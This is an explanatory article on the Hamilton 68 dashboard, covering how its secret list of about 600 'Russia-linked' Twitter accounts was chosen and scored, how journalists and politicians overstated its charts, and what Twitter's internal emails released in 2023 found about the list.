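# The Hamilton 68 dashboard and the 2023 Twitter Files dispute over its account list

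## What the Hamilton 68 dashboard measured and how its accounts were chosen

Hamilton 68 was a public website that summarised posts from about 600 Twitter accounts "linked to Russian influence". Its makers never published the names of the accounts. In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi released internal emails in which Twitter staff had concluded that few of the accounts were Russian and that many belonged to ordinary people in the West. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD), which ran the site, answered that it had never claimed otherwise. Much of the dispute is about what the site counted and how its builders chose the accounts, both of which they had described in print within a week of the launch.

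### Origins and funding

By the summer of 2017, US intelligence agencies had concluded that Russia ran a wide-ranging operation during the 2016 presidential election to discredit Hillary Clinton and help Donald Trump. Russia denied it. Part of the operation took place on social media, where staff of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg, posed as Americans. Few details were public yet, and the first Senate hearing on the social media activity was still months away.

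The Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD) started in July 2017 as a bipartisan, transatlantic initiative at the German Marshall Fund of the United States, a policy institute in Washington. Former senior national security officials from both parties sat on its advisory council. According to ASD's *Mission Statement*, its money came mainly from foundations and individual donors, and none came from social media companies. The Hewlett Foundation's *German Marshall Fund of the United States* (2018) records a grant of $600,000 over 24 months for the startup phase, awarded in January 2018. The Democracy Fund, another foundation, also gave ASD a grant.

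Four outside researchers built the dashboard. The Washington Times (2017) listed them as Clint Watts, a former FBI special agent; J.M. Berger, a fellow of the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism; Andrew Weisburd, a fellow of the Center for Cyber and Homeland Security; and Jonathon Morgan, chief executive of the company New Knowledge. Laura Rosenberger, ASD's director, provided logistical support and funding. Twitter was not involved in the project, according to *This New Website Aims to Track Russian-Backed Propaganda on Twitter* (2017), a launch-day Reuters report in Fortune.

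The site opened on 2 August 2017. It was named after No. 68 of the Federalist Papers, in which Alexander Hamilton discussed protecting American elections from foreign meddling. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD) said in its launch post, *Hamilton 68*, that the site was meant to help ordinary people, journalists and analysts recognise Russian messaging themes and spot disinformation campaigns as they began. ASD closed the site in December 2018 and replaced it the following year with Hamilton 2.0, which covered only openly state-linked accounts.

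### How the builders chose the accounts

Berger set out the method in a paper that the Alliance for Securing Democracy published on 7 August 2017. The team had worked on the subject for about three years and finalised the account list that summer. It drew the list from three starting networks, each with thousands of accounts.

For one network, the team looked for disinformation campaigns that were synchronised with RT and Sputnik, two Russian state outlets. It collected the users who promoted the material, studied the connections among them, kept those at the centre and dropped people who had shared a false story casually. Another network began with users who openly called themselves pro-Russian and tweeted mostly in support of Russian policy. The team analysed their followers and looked for a large, interconnected group that tweeted the same themes. The remaining network consisted of accounts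 that seemed to use automation to boost others already tied to Russian influence operations, and accounts that benefited from the boosting. It could therefore include people whom bots retweeted but who were not bots themselves.

Berger also described three groups of users. Russian government operations probably controlled some of the accounts. Others belonged to "patriotic" pro-Russian users with loose ties to the Russian government or none. The third group consisted of people whom the other users had influenced and who were extremely active in amplifying Russian media themes. Berger wrote that these people "may or may not understand themselves" to belong to a pro-Russian network. He did not say how many of the 600 accounts fell into each group or how many came from each starting network.

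To narrow thousands of accounts to a few hundred, the team scored each account on its interactions with the rest of its network. *Influence* measured how much reaction an account drew from other members, *exposure* measured how much it reacted to them, and *engagement* was the sum of the two. For details, Berger referred readers to two earlier studies, the first of which gives the point values. That study, *Who Matters Online* (Berger and Strathearn, 2013), awarded 5 points for a retweet, 10 for a reply, 2 for a mention outside a reply, and 25 for any of these that included a word like "call" or "email", on the theory that influential people carry their contacts beyond Twitter. Following someone earned between 1 and 10 points, depending on how often the followed account tweeted. The points counted as exposure for the person who reacted and as influence for the person who drew the reaction.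 For Hamilton 68, the team also weighted the scores by number of followers.

*In-groupness* was a more elaborate score for how closely an account's interactions and relationships tied it to the network. Its formula comes from Berger and Morgan's *The ISIS Twitter Census* (2015), a study of supporters of the Islamic State (ISIS):

(F + 8R + 16C + 4M) × R ÷ S

F is the number of network members the account follows, and R is the number who follow it. C is based on the largest clique the account belongs to, meaning a group in which everyone follows everyone else. It is the sum of how many network members each person in that clique follows. M is the number of times members mention the account outside replies. S is the number of its followers from outside the network. The last step, R ÷ S, favors accounts with a larger share of their followers inside the network. Berger and Morgan added M because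 ISIS supporters were advertising replacement accounts after a wave of suspensions, and they warned that other networks would probably need a different weight. Berger's 2017 paper has no new weights for the Russian case.

None of these terms depends on where the user lives or what the user thinks of Russia. In an invented example, Carol is a retired teacher in Ohio who supports President Trump and has never given Russia much thought. One week she shares a false story about a senator that RT is also pushing, which puts her in a starting network. She follows 30 other members, all of whom tweet at least ten times a day (300 points), has retweeted members 40 times (200) and has replied to them 20 times (200). Her exposure is 700. Twenty members follow her, and she tweets more than ten times a day (200); members have retweeted her 30 times (150). Her influence is 350, and her engagement is 1,050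 on the 2013 points.

Carol's small following raises her in-groupness score. She has 60 followers, 20 inside the network and 40 outside, so her multiplier is 20/40, or 0.5. A radio host with the same ties to the network and 2,000 outside followers would have a multiplier of 0.01 and a score one-fiftieth of hers. The team tried to remove casual sharers, but it identified them by their position in the network, and Carol's is central. She fits Berger's description of a user who has come under the influence of others and may not know it.

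The full in-groupness score took weeks or months to compute because Twitter limited how fast outsiders could collect lists of followers. Morgan and Berger therefore trained a machine-learning model on existing scores and hand-checked accounts to produce a fast version. Berger reported that its results were "very comparable" to the full score but gave no numbers. An earlier predictive model, which Berger and Morgan built from a subset of their ISIS data, was right for 80 percent of 5,895 hand-checked accounts, compared with 98 percent for the full score. The fast version may well have been better than this earlier model, but outsiders had no evidence of its accuracy beyond Berger's statement.

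The team needed another new metric to find the bots. Berger had noticed that some accounts with 5,000 or 10,000 followers ranked among the ten most influential in a network, alongside accounts with 100,000 or even millions. He suspected, correctly, that bots were retweeting them. Many of these outliers also looked like bots, and some tweeted hundreds of times a day. The team used the suspected bots as seeds for a further network and scored its members with the fast in-groupness metric. High scorers had connections similar to those of the seeds, which is weaker evidence of automation than a direct test of each account would have provided.

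Finally, the team manually reviewed the whole list to remove what Berger called noise. The only rule he described was to remove accounts that used a particular automated-tweeting application, whose relation to Russian operations the team had not yet worked out.

### The claim of 98 percent accuracy

Berger wrote that the team believed the list to be "at least 98 percent accurate", meaning up to 12 of the 600 accounts might not be relevant. ASD later cited the possible errors as one reason for keeping the names secret.

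An account counted as "relevant", and so correctly chosen, if it belonged to a network that took part in Russian influence campaigns, and Berger included unknowing participation. By that standard, Carol was correctly included. The 98 percent figure would have been the same whether 5 percent or 95 percent of the accounts were under Russian control. Only Twitter's staff, who could see registration data, could try to measure that share. On launch day, Berger told Reuters, in a report carried by Fortune, that the team was not saying everyone on the list was "getting a paycheck from the Kremlin". But a reader who saw "98 percent accurate" next to "Russian influence operations" could easily assume the figure referred to Russian accounts.

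Even as a claim about relevance, the figure was a belief based on the manual review and on how the metrics had performed in the two earlier studies. Berger did not report hand-checking a sample from the Russian networks to measure an error rate for them, so the main question about the figure is how far the earlier results apply to those networks.

In the 2013 study, Berger and Strathearn started with 12 prominent white nationalist accounts and scored their 3,542 followers. They then read accounts by hand and found that 44 percent of a random sample of the followers were openly engaged with white nationalism. The share was 95 percent among the 100 followers with the highest combined scores, 83 percent among the top 200 and 74 percent among the top 400. The same procedure was less accurate for followers of anarchist accounts, where 70 percent of the top 100 fit the category, or 90 percent if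 related movements such as Occupy were included.

The in-groupness score did better. Berger and Morgan began with 454 ISIS supporters and the roughly 49,000 accounts they followed. After dropping likely bots and accounts with more than 50,000 followers, they ranked the remaining 43,538 by this score. Hand-checking showed that 98.5 percent of the top 200 were ISIS supporters. The share was 76.8 percent around rank 20,000 and 26.3 percent around rank 40,000.

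The metrics worked, and were most accurate at the very top of a large ranking. Suppose ASD took 200 accounts from each of its three networks (the real split is unknown). Among the top 200 accounts, the 2013 metric was right 83 percent of the time on the white nationalist set, and the 2015 metric was right 98.5 percent of the time on the ISIS set. But 200 accounts were nearly 6 percent of the ranked white nationalist set and only about half a percent of the ISIS set. Berger described the size of the Russian networks only as "thousands", so the ISIS result may overstate how accurate the metrics were for them.

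Berger and Morgan collected the accounts that ISIS supporters followed. They deliberately avoided lists of the supporters' followers, which tend to fill up with observers, adversaries and researchers. The Hamilton team did analyse followers for its pro-Russian network, as the 2013 study had done. Close to half of that study's random sample showed no open sign of support for the ideology.

A harder problem is defining a correct answer. ISIS supporters and white nationalists often announce themselves, so a checker could read the tweets or look for a black flag in the profile picture or the word "Aryan" in the user name. That evidence was independent of the score. Openly pro-Russian users offer similar evidence, but Carol does not. If a relevant account is defined as one that is closely tied to the network and repeats its themes, a high score nearly amounts to meeting the definition, and checking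 one against the other proves little. Berger and Morgan had a mild form of this problem in 2015, when some high-scoring accounts did not openly support ISIS but seemed to be sources of information that supporters found useful. They could count those accounts as misses, but accounts of that kind could pass under the looser test of relevance in 2017.

The themes made the problem worse, because many of them were also part of ordinary American politics. Berger and Strathearn had already seen a similar overlap among the followers of white nationalists on Twitter. The followers' most common hashtag was #tcot, for "top conservatives on Twitter", and its share of all hashtags rose from 10 percent in the full set to 20 percent among the 50 most influential users. They cautioned against reading too much into this, since they had collected the data during the 2012 election campaign. They could still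 tell a white nationalist from a conservative by reading the account, but that may not be enough to tell a Trump supporter from a Russian troll who shares the same articles.

I think the 98 percent figure was a reasonable guess for the openly pro-Russian accounts but was much less well supported for the rest.

### What the screen showed

The top of the page carried English-language tweets from official Russian outlets and a short note on the themes of the day. Charts below covered the hashtags, topics (words other than hashtags) and links tweeted by the 600 accounts. For each category, the charts showed the items tweeted most over the past 48 hours and the items with the largest percentage increase. Percentages can mislead when numbers are small, because a hashtag that goes from 2 uses to 20 has risen by 900 percent.

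The charts counted only how many times the monitored accounts had used an item. An item's presence did not mean that it came from Russia. Berger wrote that third parties probably created most of the content and that the accounts often circulated a story to attack it. About six months after the launch, the Alliance for Securing Democracy repeated these points in a set of clarifications and added that the accounts were not a representative sample of Russian-linked accounts, although the launch post had referred to "providing a representative snapshot" of Russia's English-language operations.

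ASD's review of the first year, *A View from the Digital Trenches* (Schafer 2018), shows how large the counts were. On 24 September 2017, the first Sunday after President Trump called on the owners of American football teams to punish players who knelt during the national anthem, the monitored accounts sent 26,123 tweets, their highest total that month. "NFL" was the second most common topic, and four of the ten leading hashtags concerned the protests. The accounts used the top hashtag, #TakeTheKnee, 106 times.

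That is about one tweet in 250. Fewer than one in five accounts used the hashtag, even if none used it twice. A hashtag could therefore lead the chart on one of the busiest days of 2017 with a count that would be tiny beside the traffic of a national controversy. An early report in the Washington Times suggests how easily people overlooked this. The paper wrote that #FireMcMaster, a call to dismiss Trump's national security adviser, was the top hashtag among the 600 accounts and "was tweeted more than 50,000 times". On the most active day in Schafer's figures, 14 April 2018, the accounts sent 33,139 tweets in total. If the 50,000 figure is right, it almost certainly refers to Twitter as a whole.

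Millions of Americans were arguing about the anthem that Sunday, so the monitored accounts may have just been following the news. If they devoted a far larger share of their tweets to it than other users did, or started earlier, they might have been pushing it. The dashboard had no baseline from the rest of Twitter to check this against. Schafer conceded that it would be "impossible to claim", from Hamilton data alone, that Russian-linked accounts were driving a conversation, and he thought it likely that activity on the dashboard sometimes just mirrored wider trends. He also called "Russian-linked" an imperfect term, since accounts that regularly promoted Russian narratives did not necessarily have links to Russia.

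Schafer had one outside check, a set of tweets from known IRA accounts published by researchers at Clemson University. More than 60 percent of the 1,140 English-language tweets in his sample from that day concerned the protests. The next day, 23 IRA accounts tweeted an article from the American site TruthFeedNews, which was also the link that most often accompanied #TakeTheKnee on the dashboard. The shared link is better evidence than a shared topic because it is more specific, but it has another possible explanation, since Trump supporters who read the site would have shared the article too.

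The dashboard was more informative about subjects that few Americans were discussing. In tweets about Ukraine, the accounts linked most often to RT, followed by Stalkerzone, a blog that Schafer attributed to a pro-Russian separatist and that ranked around 650,000th in the world by traffic. On 13 March 2018, the day after Britain named the nerve agent used against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, seven of the ten leading links were about the case. The accounts also circulated a 1999 *New York Times* article about an American clean-up of a chemical weapons plant in Uzbekistan, and Sputnik ran a story on the same theme a day later. People mainly interested in American politics would be unlikely to produce that pattern by themselves, so at least part of the list was capturing the Russian influence activity that the dashboard was built to track.

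The charts pooled all the accounts, so they could not show whether the users who linked to Stalkerzone were the same ones who tweeted about football. Schafer reported evidence that most accounts tweeted about a mix of subjects, but nobody outside the project could check this from the totals.

The most prolific accounts also contributed the most to the dashboard's totals. Around May 2018, ASD removed several accounts, mainly automated ones, after a manual review found that their operators were using them for other purposes and they were no longer relevant. Until then, the dashboard had continued to count their tweets. The highest daily count fell from 24,365 tweets in March to 18,631 in June. Suspensions by Twitter and natural attrition also reduced activity over the year, but Schafer attributed the sharp drop to the removals and warned against interpreting it as a Russian retreat.

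## How journalists and politicians used the dashboard, and what early critics said

Most news stories about Hamilton 68 started with a hashtag at the top of its charts, which showed only that the 600 monitored accounts were using the hashtag a lot. Many journalists and politicians also made claims about who had started the hashtag, how much of its traffic came from Russia or whether the accounts were bots, none of which the charts showed. The people behind the dashboard sometimes made such claims too.

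### #FireMcMaster

Right-wing activists wanted President Trump to fire his national security adviser, H.R. McMaster, who had pushed several conservatives off the National Security Council staff. On 3 August 2017, within days of the dashboard's launch, the journalist Alexander Panetta tweeted a picture of it, which he said showed "today's top messaging priority from the Kremlin". Media Matters, a liberal media-monitoring group, included the tweet in an early story, *Russia-linked bots are promoting the ouster of national security adviser McMaster*.

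Peter Baker cited the dashboard in The New York Times the next day. Schafer later counted this as an early success because Baker had drawn attention to Russian attempts to amplify the hashtag. But Baker's first paragraphs, which survive in History News Network's *Trump Defends McMaster as Conservatives Seek His Dismissal*, focus on the Americans involved and describe a "full-bore campaign by the nationalist wing" of Trump's coalition. That emphasis fits what the dashboard could show, which was that a group of accounts had joined in.

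Others described the list less carefully. On 7 August The Soufan Center's *U.S. Politics in the Disinformation Era* (2017), a daily brief from a security research group, called it "600 Twitter bot accounts", although Berger's paper of the same day said it included ordinary users. Clint Watts, one of the dashboard's builders, seems to have added to the confusion. According to Morris's *Former FBI Agent Says Russian Twitter Bots Were Behind Push* (2017), Watts said that Russian-controlled bots had helped amplify the calls for McMaster's dismissal. An NPR host introduced him with a similar claim the same day in WFAE's *Russian Bots Tweeting Calls To Fire McMaster, Former FBI Agent Says* (2017). Even Watts's own institute, the Foreign Policy Research Institute, called the dashboard a "Bot-Tracking Website" that month in the title of *Fox Fellow Clint Watts's Bot-Tracking Website Criticized by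 Russian-Controlled Sputnik News* (2017).

Russia did take part in the campaign. Schafer found at least 11 IRA accounts that called for McMaster's dismissal on 2 August, including one with more than 140,000 followers that posed as the voice of Tennessee Republicans. DFRLab's *#FireMcMaster, explained*, an analysis by a group that studies online disinformation, found that Stranahan, a Sputnik presenter, used the hashtag 25 times between 3 and 7 August and urged others to retweet it. These findings are better evidence than the dashboard's ranking because they concern named accounts that other people could look up. But they don't show that Russia made much difference to a campaign that American conservatives were already running.

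### #ReleaseTheMemo

The dashboard had its greatest effect on Congress in January 2018. Republican staff on Devin Nunes's House Intelligence Committee had written a short classified memo about the FBI's investigation of Trump's campaign. It alleged that agents had used flawed information from Christopher Steele, a former British spy, to get a court order to surveil Carter Page, a campaign adviser. Democrats said the memo was misleading and was meant to discredit Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference.

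On Thursday 18 January the committee's Republicans voted to let every member of the House read the memo. Within hours, people on Twitter were using #ReleaseTheMemo to demand that the public see it too. WikiLeaks was an early promoter, followed by the president's son Donald Trump Jr. and several Republican members of Congress.

By Friday the hashtag was at the top of the dashboard. Schafer, who helped run the site, told the Associated Press that he had "never seen any single hashtag that has had this amount of activity behind it". LoBianco and O'Brien (2018), in *On Russian robots and the secret memo*, reported that most of the 600 accounts were promoting it and that ASD considered this the most coordinated effort since the launch. But Schafer also told them he guessed the hashtag had "started organically" and the accounts might simply have "hopped on it".

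The news site The Hill reported that the accounts' use of the hashtag had risen by 286,700 percent. The figure is so large partly because the hashtag was new. But even if the accounts had used it only once before, a rise of that size would mean 2,868 uses, 27 times the 106 that put #TakeTheKnee at the top of the chart during the anthem protests. If The Hill's figure is right, the spike was real and very unusual for the list.

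The accounts' total output was less unusual. They sent 26,144 tweets on 19 January, 21 more than on the Sunday of the anthem protests and about 2,000 fewer than on 1 November, when the main subject was a terrorist attack in New York. So they had focused on one hashtag without tweeting much more than on other busy days. A coordinated Russian push could produce that pattern, but so could a list with many Trump supporters on it, on a day when Trump supporters were all discussing the same thing.

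### The letters to Twitter and Facebook

On 23 January, Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Adam Schiff, the senior Democrats on the Senate Judiciary and House Intelligence committees, wrote to the heads of Twitter and Facebook. "If these reports are accurate," they said, "we are witnessing an ongoing attack by the Russian government" (Feinstein and Schiff, 2018). They asked the companies to find out within three days how many accounts linked to Russian influence operations were involved, how often they had posted and how many legitimate users had seen the posts.

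For the dashboard's findings, Feinstein and Schiff's letter relied on news stories. It quoted The Hill's description of the accounts as "believed to be operated by Kremlin-linked groups", a broader claim than Berger had made. He had said that this was probably true of some accounts, and that others belonged to people with no ties to the Russian government. The headline of the Senate Judiciary Committee's official announcement, *Feinstein, Schiff Request Twitter and Facebook Conduct Investigation of Russian Bot Activity*, added a reference to bots. Two other Democratic senators, Richard Blumenthal and Sheldon Whitehouse, also wrote to Twitter that day. They cited ASD as evidence that "nefarious Russian accounts" were promoting #SchumerShutdown, a hashtag blaming the Senate's top Democrat for a government shutdown (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal and Whitehouse Call on Twitter to Inform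 All Users*, 2018).

A careful reporter could have avoided these mistakes at the time. A Washington Post story, which ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *Top Democrats warn of ongoing attack by the Russian government* (2018), said that some of the accounts supported Russian efforts unwittingly and that Russia did not directly control many of them. It also said that the dashboard did not measure how much of the conversation came from Russian-linked accounts. Measuring that would require a broad, representative sample of tweets about the memo and information on who sent them, which would typically take weeks or months.

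The Post also quoted Jonathon Morgan, another of the builders, who said his group had found about 400 Russian bot accounts created that January. This finding was separate from the dashboard's, and Morgan did not explain in the article how his group knew the accounts were Russian. A new account that tweets a political slogan may belong to a troll or to someone who joined Twitter because of the news.

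Twitter's own early findings suggested that Russia was not driving the #ReleaseTheMemo hashtag. A source told the Daily Beast that authentic American accounts were driving it, according to American Thinker's *Twitter says #ReleaseTheMemo campaign not being driven by Russia* (2018). In its formal reply on 26 January, Twitter said that a preliminary analysis of geographical data had not found "any significant activity connected to Russia". It said that prominent users with many followers had helped spread the hashtag, and it questioned the dashboard because ASD would not disclose the accounts, as Reuters' *Democrats press Facebook, Twitter again to probe Russia links to Republican memo* reported. Twitter's staff were blunter in private emails that became public in 2023.

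In a second letter on 31 January, Feinstein and Schiff complained that Twitter had looked only at "original content" and had not said whether Russian accounts were retweeting it. They quoted the dashboard's warning that the network often amplified content made by people with no direct link to Russia. They also asked whether Twitter had looked beyond known IRA accounts, and whether it had relied on internet addresses or on the locations users gave.

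These were good questions, because a Russian operator who hid his location could look American in geographical data, and Twitter had already told the Senate that technology limited what it could determine about a user's origin. Twitter's answer therefore did not prove that Russians were absent, but it was evidence against the idea that they were driving the hashtag. The dashboard offered no evidence for that idea, since it had no data on the rest of Twitter.

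### What later data showed

More evidence emerged when Twitter began publishing tweets from accounts it had tied to foreign governments. In its 2023 fact sheet, the Alliance for Securing Democracy said these accounts had mentioned #ReleaseTheMemo more than 5,000 times. Some of the accounts belonged to the IRA and appeared in a dataset that Twitter released in January 2019. Schafer had already found an IRA account, posing as a conservative woman, that urged its followers on 29 January 2018 to press harder for the memo's release. A few days later another IRA account, posing as a Black Lives Matter activist, mocked Republicans for publishing it.

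So a foreign operation did take part, but the 5,000 mentions seem to have been a small share of the traffic. Molly McKew, a writer on information warfare, investigated the campaign for Politico, and an MSNBC host who credited her for his facts said that users had shared the hashtag more than half a million times. If that is roughly right, the accounts that Twitter identified produced about 1 percent of the traffic or less. This is a rough comparison, since the two counts may cover different dates and Twitter probably did not catch every foreign account. Even if it missed four out of five, the share would be only about 5 percent.

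According to the fact sheet, ASD's analysts had also concluded during the campaign that Russian-linked accounts probably made up only "a very, very small percentage" of the activity around the hashtag. McKew gave a higher figure, telling NPR (2018) that the Russian presence in such campaigns was usually around 15 percent. She was describing campaigns in general, but she still thought that Russia had helped drive the debate. A small group can matter if it acts early or reaches influential people, so the 1 percent figure does not rule out some influence. But the low share and the number of prominent Americans promoting the hashtag make it very unlikely that the hashtag depended on Russia.

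The 5,000 mentions are also weak evidence that the account list was accurate. They came from accounts that Twitter had identified with its own data, and ASD did not say how many of those accounts the dashboard had been monitoring.

### The wider press record

*Mother Jones*, a left-leaning magazine, used the dashboard repeatedly. On 12 January 2018 it ran an article by Denise Clifton, "Putin's Trolls Are Targeting Trump's GOP Critics—Especially John McCain". Later that month it covered the Feinstein and Schiff letter, referring to "widespread reports of Russia-linked bots" and quoting Schafer. The McCain headline went further than the dashboard alone could support, since nobody outside the project knew which accounts belonged to trolls. But a later US criminal complaint against an IRA accountant gave the claim some support, quoting an instruction to staff to portray McCain as an "old geezer".

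After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, on 14 February 2018, The New York Times reported that automated accounts linked to Russia had rushed to post about the shooting. Mathew Ingram of the Columbia Journalism Review noted in *Are Russian trolls behind everything?* (2018) that the Times had relied partly on Hamilton 68. Millions of people were tweeting about Parkland, so any list of politically active accounts would have shown a surge. Schafer made a similar point about an earlier shooting in Las Vegas, saying the first burst of tweets "almost certainly mirrored" a rise in general traffic. He could check the Las Vegas data against IRA tweets, about a third of which concerned the shooting. By early 2018 Twitter had suspended so many IRA accounts that the same check was difficult for Parkland.

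News stories sometimes claimed far more than the data showed. Newsweek and the site Raw Story published articles saying that Russian trolls had driven Senator Al Franken from office after several women accused him of sexual misconduct. Newsweek reported that Hamilton 68 had called the campaign against him "officially a Russian intelligence operation", which the project denied saying. The fact-checking site Snopes found that one article supposedly used to push Franken out had appeared after he resigned. Both outlets withdrew their stories. Ingram also had to correct his column, which had repeated the false quotation.

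A similar mistake followed that spring, when advertisers were leaving Laura Ingraham's Fox News show. Business Insider reported that Russian bots were rallying behind her, and a CNN commentator then described Hamilton 68 as "a project that tracks Russian bots", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet that investigated the coverage. ASD later cited this as a case where it had disputed reporters' use of its data.

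Nobody seems to have counted such stories systematically. In his Twitter Files thread of January 2023, Taibbi estimated that there were "hundreds if not thousands". He later published a list of quotations from one cable channel, Racket News' *MSNBC Mentions Hamilton 68 Over 100 Times*. The title is misleading, because most of the quotations do not mention the dashboard. Taibbi included remarks about Russian bots that he judged to come from its data, and said he had removed any with another possible source. But The Informer Post's repost, *MSNBC Mentions Hamilton 68 Over 100*, still contains several remarks about McKew's article.

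The list is more useful as a record of what viewers heard. On 24 January 2018 Jeremy Bash, a commentator, said that the #ReleaseTheMemo effort was "being fuelled completely by the Russian Federation". Over the following days the host Joe Scarborough repeatedly described the bots as the work of Russian intelligence agencies. The reporter Ken Dilanian described the source more accurately, telling viewers that the site tracked 600 "Russia-linked accounts" and did not name them, but he also talked about "Russian bots" in the same coverage. Morgan said on the channel on 12 February that accounts historically associated with Russian disinformation had heavily promoted the hashtag, without saying how small their share was.

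### The early critics

Critics had objected to the dashboard from its first week. In *Tracking Russian propaganda in real time*, an opinion piece for the Russia-focused news site Meduza, Kevin Rothrock compared it with PropOrNot, an anonymous website that had published a list of supposed Russian propaganda outlets in 2016. Because PropOrNot named the outlets, others could see that some were merely outside the political mainstream, and its reputation collapsed. Hamilton 68, by contrast, had respected experts behind it and kept its list secret. Rothrock wrote that 98 percent accuracy was "an easy claim to defend, when you won't tell anyone who's on the list".

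Rothrock also asked how anyone could know that the bots on the list still worked for Russia, since a shoe company or a vitamin manufacturer might have hired them for a campaign. He called this a "wild, silly hypothetical", but ASD did remove repurposed accounts around May 2018.

Others also objected to the secrecy. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, called the methodology "unfalsifiable" during the memo dispute. He had an interest in the matter, but he was right that an outsider could not show that any particular account was on the list by mistake. Taibbi, writing in Rolling Stone in March 2018, complained of a "secret methodology". Berger had published an outline of the method, but the list itself was secret. Glenn Greenwald of The Intercept also criticised the refusal to name the accounts. According to Ingram, he further argued that readers should distrust ASD's conclusions because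 hawkish figures such as Bill Kristol and Michael Chertoff backed it. Their backing was a reason to want the list checked, but not evidence about whether it was accurate.

James Carden raised a different problem in The Nation on 7 August 2017, arguing that the dashboard seemed to treat factual news as Russian propaganda. Rothrock had a good example from launch day, when the page displayed an RT America tweet about an explosion at a school in Minneapolis. The explosion was real, and American outlets would naturally cover it too. The Alliance for Securing Democracy conceded part of this point in its early-2018 clarifications, writing that it was "INCORRECT" to describe the content that the accounts linked to as Russian propaganda and that the content was merely "RELEVANT to Russian messaging themes". The distinction is fair, but it is hard to see on a chart of popular links under a heading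 about Russian influence operations.

In the best-known criticism, published on 28 February 2018, Miriam Elder and Charlie Warzel of BuzzFeed News argued that reporters were blaming Russian bots for almost everything, usually relying on this one dashboard. They pointed out that Americans ran automated accounts too. Jonathan Albright, a researcher at Columbia University, had found that the most influential political bot account of late 2016 belonged to a 68-year-old man in Chicago.

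Watts largely agreed with them. He said he was not "convinced on this bot thing" and thought the story was "overdone", remarks that his own institute, the Foreign Policy Research Institute, repeated in *Fox Fellow Clint Watts Quoted in the Nation* (2018). He told BuzzFeed News that the accounts were not all in Russia and that some belonged to people who were sincerely passionate about promoting Russia. He also recalled having to calm Senate staff who had panicked at something on the dashboard. His emphasis had changed considerably since the previous August.

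At about the same time, ASD published clarifications saying that the dashboard did not "track bots". It said that the accounts included bots, trolls and real users, and that many were not in Russia. ASD also repeated its warnings about reading too much into the charts. Reporters who read this page should have been able to avoid most of the errors above, but the memo story had already run by then.

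### Why the list stayed secret, and whether anyone could have checked it

ASD's first reason for keeping the account list secret was that the operators of exposed accounts would change their behavior, or abandon the accounts and return under new names. This is convincing for accounts run by a troll factory, but less so for someone like Carol, the retired teacher in the earlier example, who has no operation to hide. It also became much less convincing in December 2018, when ASD closed the site.

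The second reason was that the dashboard tracked the behavior of the whole network, and a published list would draw attention to individuals. At the launch, ASD had said it did not want to be "dragged into hundreds of individual debates over which troll fits which role". But the network's overall behavior depends on which accounts are included. If half of them belonged to people like Carol, a chart of the network's most used hashtags would mostly show American conservative opinion.

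ASD's strongest reason for keeping the list secret was ethical. Some people on it might not understand their role in the network, up to 2 percent of the accounts might not be relevant, and ASD did not want to publicly link anyone to a disinformation campaign by mistake. Publishing the list could have led to the harassment of hundreds of people who had done nothing wrong. Secrecy protected them but also meant they could not object to being counted.

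None of these reasons ruled out a confidential audit. ASD could have given the list to two or three outside researchers who agreed not to name anyone. At ten minutes per account, one person could read all 600 in 100 hours. The researchers could have mixed in several hundred accounts of ordinary people who tweeted a lot about politics, judged each account without knowing which set it came from, and then compared how many in each set regularly promoted Russian themes. A result of 90 percent for the list and 10 percent for the others would have meant the method worked, while 60 and 50 would have meant the dashboard was mostly measuring ordinary political tweeting. The researchers could have published these percentages without naming any accounts.

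Researchers conducting such an audit would have seen only public information, and a good troll looks like a real American. Only Twitter could check registration records and internet addresses, but it might have disrupted the dashboard by suspending some of the accounts once it had the list. The list could also have leaked. Still, an outside audit could have tested the claim of 98 percent relevance, and Twitter could have estimated how many accounts were in Russia. ASD did not discuss either option in its clarifications.

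## What Twitter's internal records and the people on the list showed

Twitter could work out which accounts were on the list without ASD's help. To update its charts, the dashboard's software had to keep requesting new tweets from those accounts through Twitter's application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs fetch data from the company. Twitter's staff could see which accounts the software requested and compile the list from their names.

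In the autumn of 2017, Yoel Roth worked out which accounts were on the Hamilton 68 list. He was a trust and safety official who led Twitter's search for Russian accounts, and he later ran the whole division. "At long last I've been able to reverse-engineer the list," he told colleagues on 3 October, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that transcribed and dated many of the Twitter Files emails.

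In *Statement of Yoel Roth, PhD*, his written testimony to Congress, Roth (2023) recalled his "rage" at finding Russian troll accounts named "Pamela Moore" and "Crystal Johnson". Their supposed owners were women in Wisconsin and New York, but the accounts' phone numbers traced back to St Petersburg. Roth's knowledge of how a Russian operation looked in Twitter's private data makes his low opinion of the list more credible.

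His emails stayed private until 27 January 2023, when Taibbi published excerpts as number 15 of the Twitter Files. Journalists produced the series after Elon Musk bought Twitter and gave them access to its internal documents. Taibbi posted a thread, *Move Over, Jayson Blair* (2023), and a longer article on his site, Racket News. Blair was a New York Times reporter who invented stories, and Taibbi argued that the dashboard was a bigger fraud than Blair's.

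### What Roth found

The reconstructed list had 644 accounts. Only 36 of them, or 5.6 percent, were registered in Russia, and many of those were associated with RT. English-language accounts made up 86 percent of the list. Taibbi also reported that between a fifth and a third of the accounts, or about 130 to 215, were "spammy" or nearly dead, or had little reach. Soon afterwards he told the journalist Chris Hedges that this group made up less than 20 percent of the list. He said most of the other accounts belonged to real people in the United States, Canada and Britain.

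The secret part of the list may have included fewer than 36 Russian-registered accounts, because some of the 36 may have been official accounts that the dashboard showed openly. The top of the dashboard displayed tweets from official Russian outlets, and the software would have had to request those too. Taibbi told Hedges that the reconstructed list included accounts belonging to RT, Sputnik, Russian embassies and, he thought, the foreign ministry. ASD had said it monitored about 600 accounts for its charts, so some of the other 44 on the list could be the official accounts at the top of the page.

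Twitter looked for bots by checking the accounts against its own internal labels, including ones that kept accounts out of search results or trending topics. Staff noticed that the nearly inactive accounts were not amplifying the real ones. This seems inconsistent with the published method, which had automated accounts that boosted others as one of its three starting points. The bots may have stopped boosting by the time Twitter looked, or the fast version of the in-groupness score may have picked up junk accounts. Taibbi did not publish enough of the analysis to tell which.

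Roth's first reaction, in October 2017, was to call the selection "bizarre, and seemingly quite arbitrary" and say that it strongly favored pro-Trump accounts. In January 2018 he complained of the dashboard's "shoddy methodology" and wrote that people on the list had been "unilaterally labeled Russian stooges without evidence or recourse". By February he had concluded that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian, nor strongly bots; they're just generally right-leaning users".

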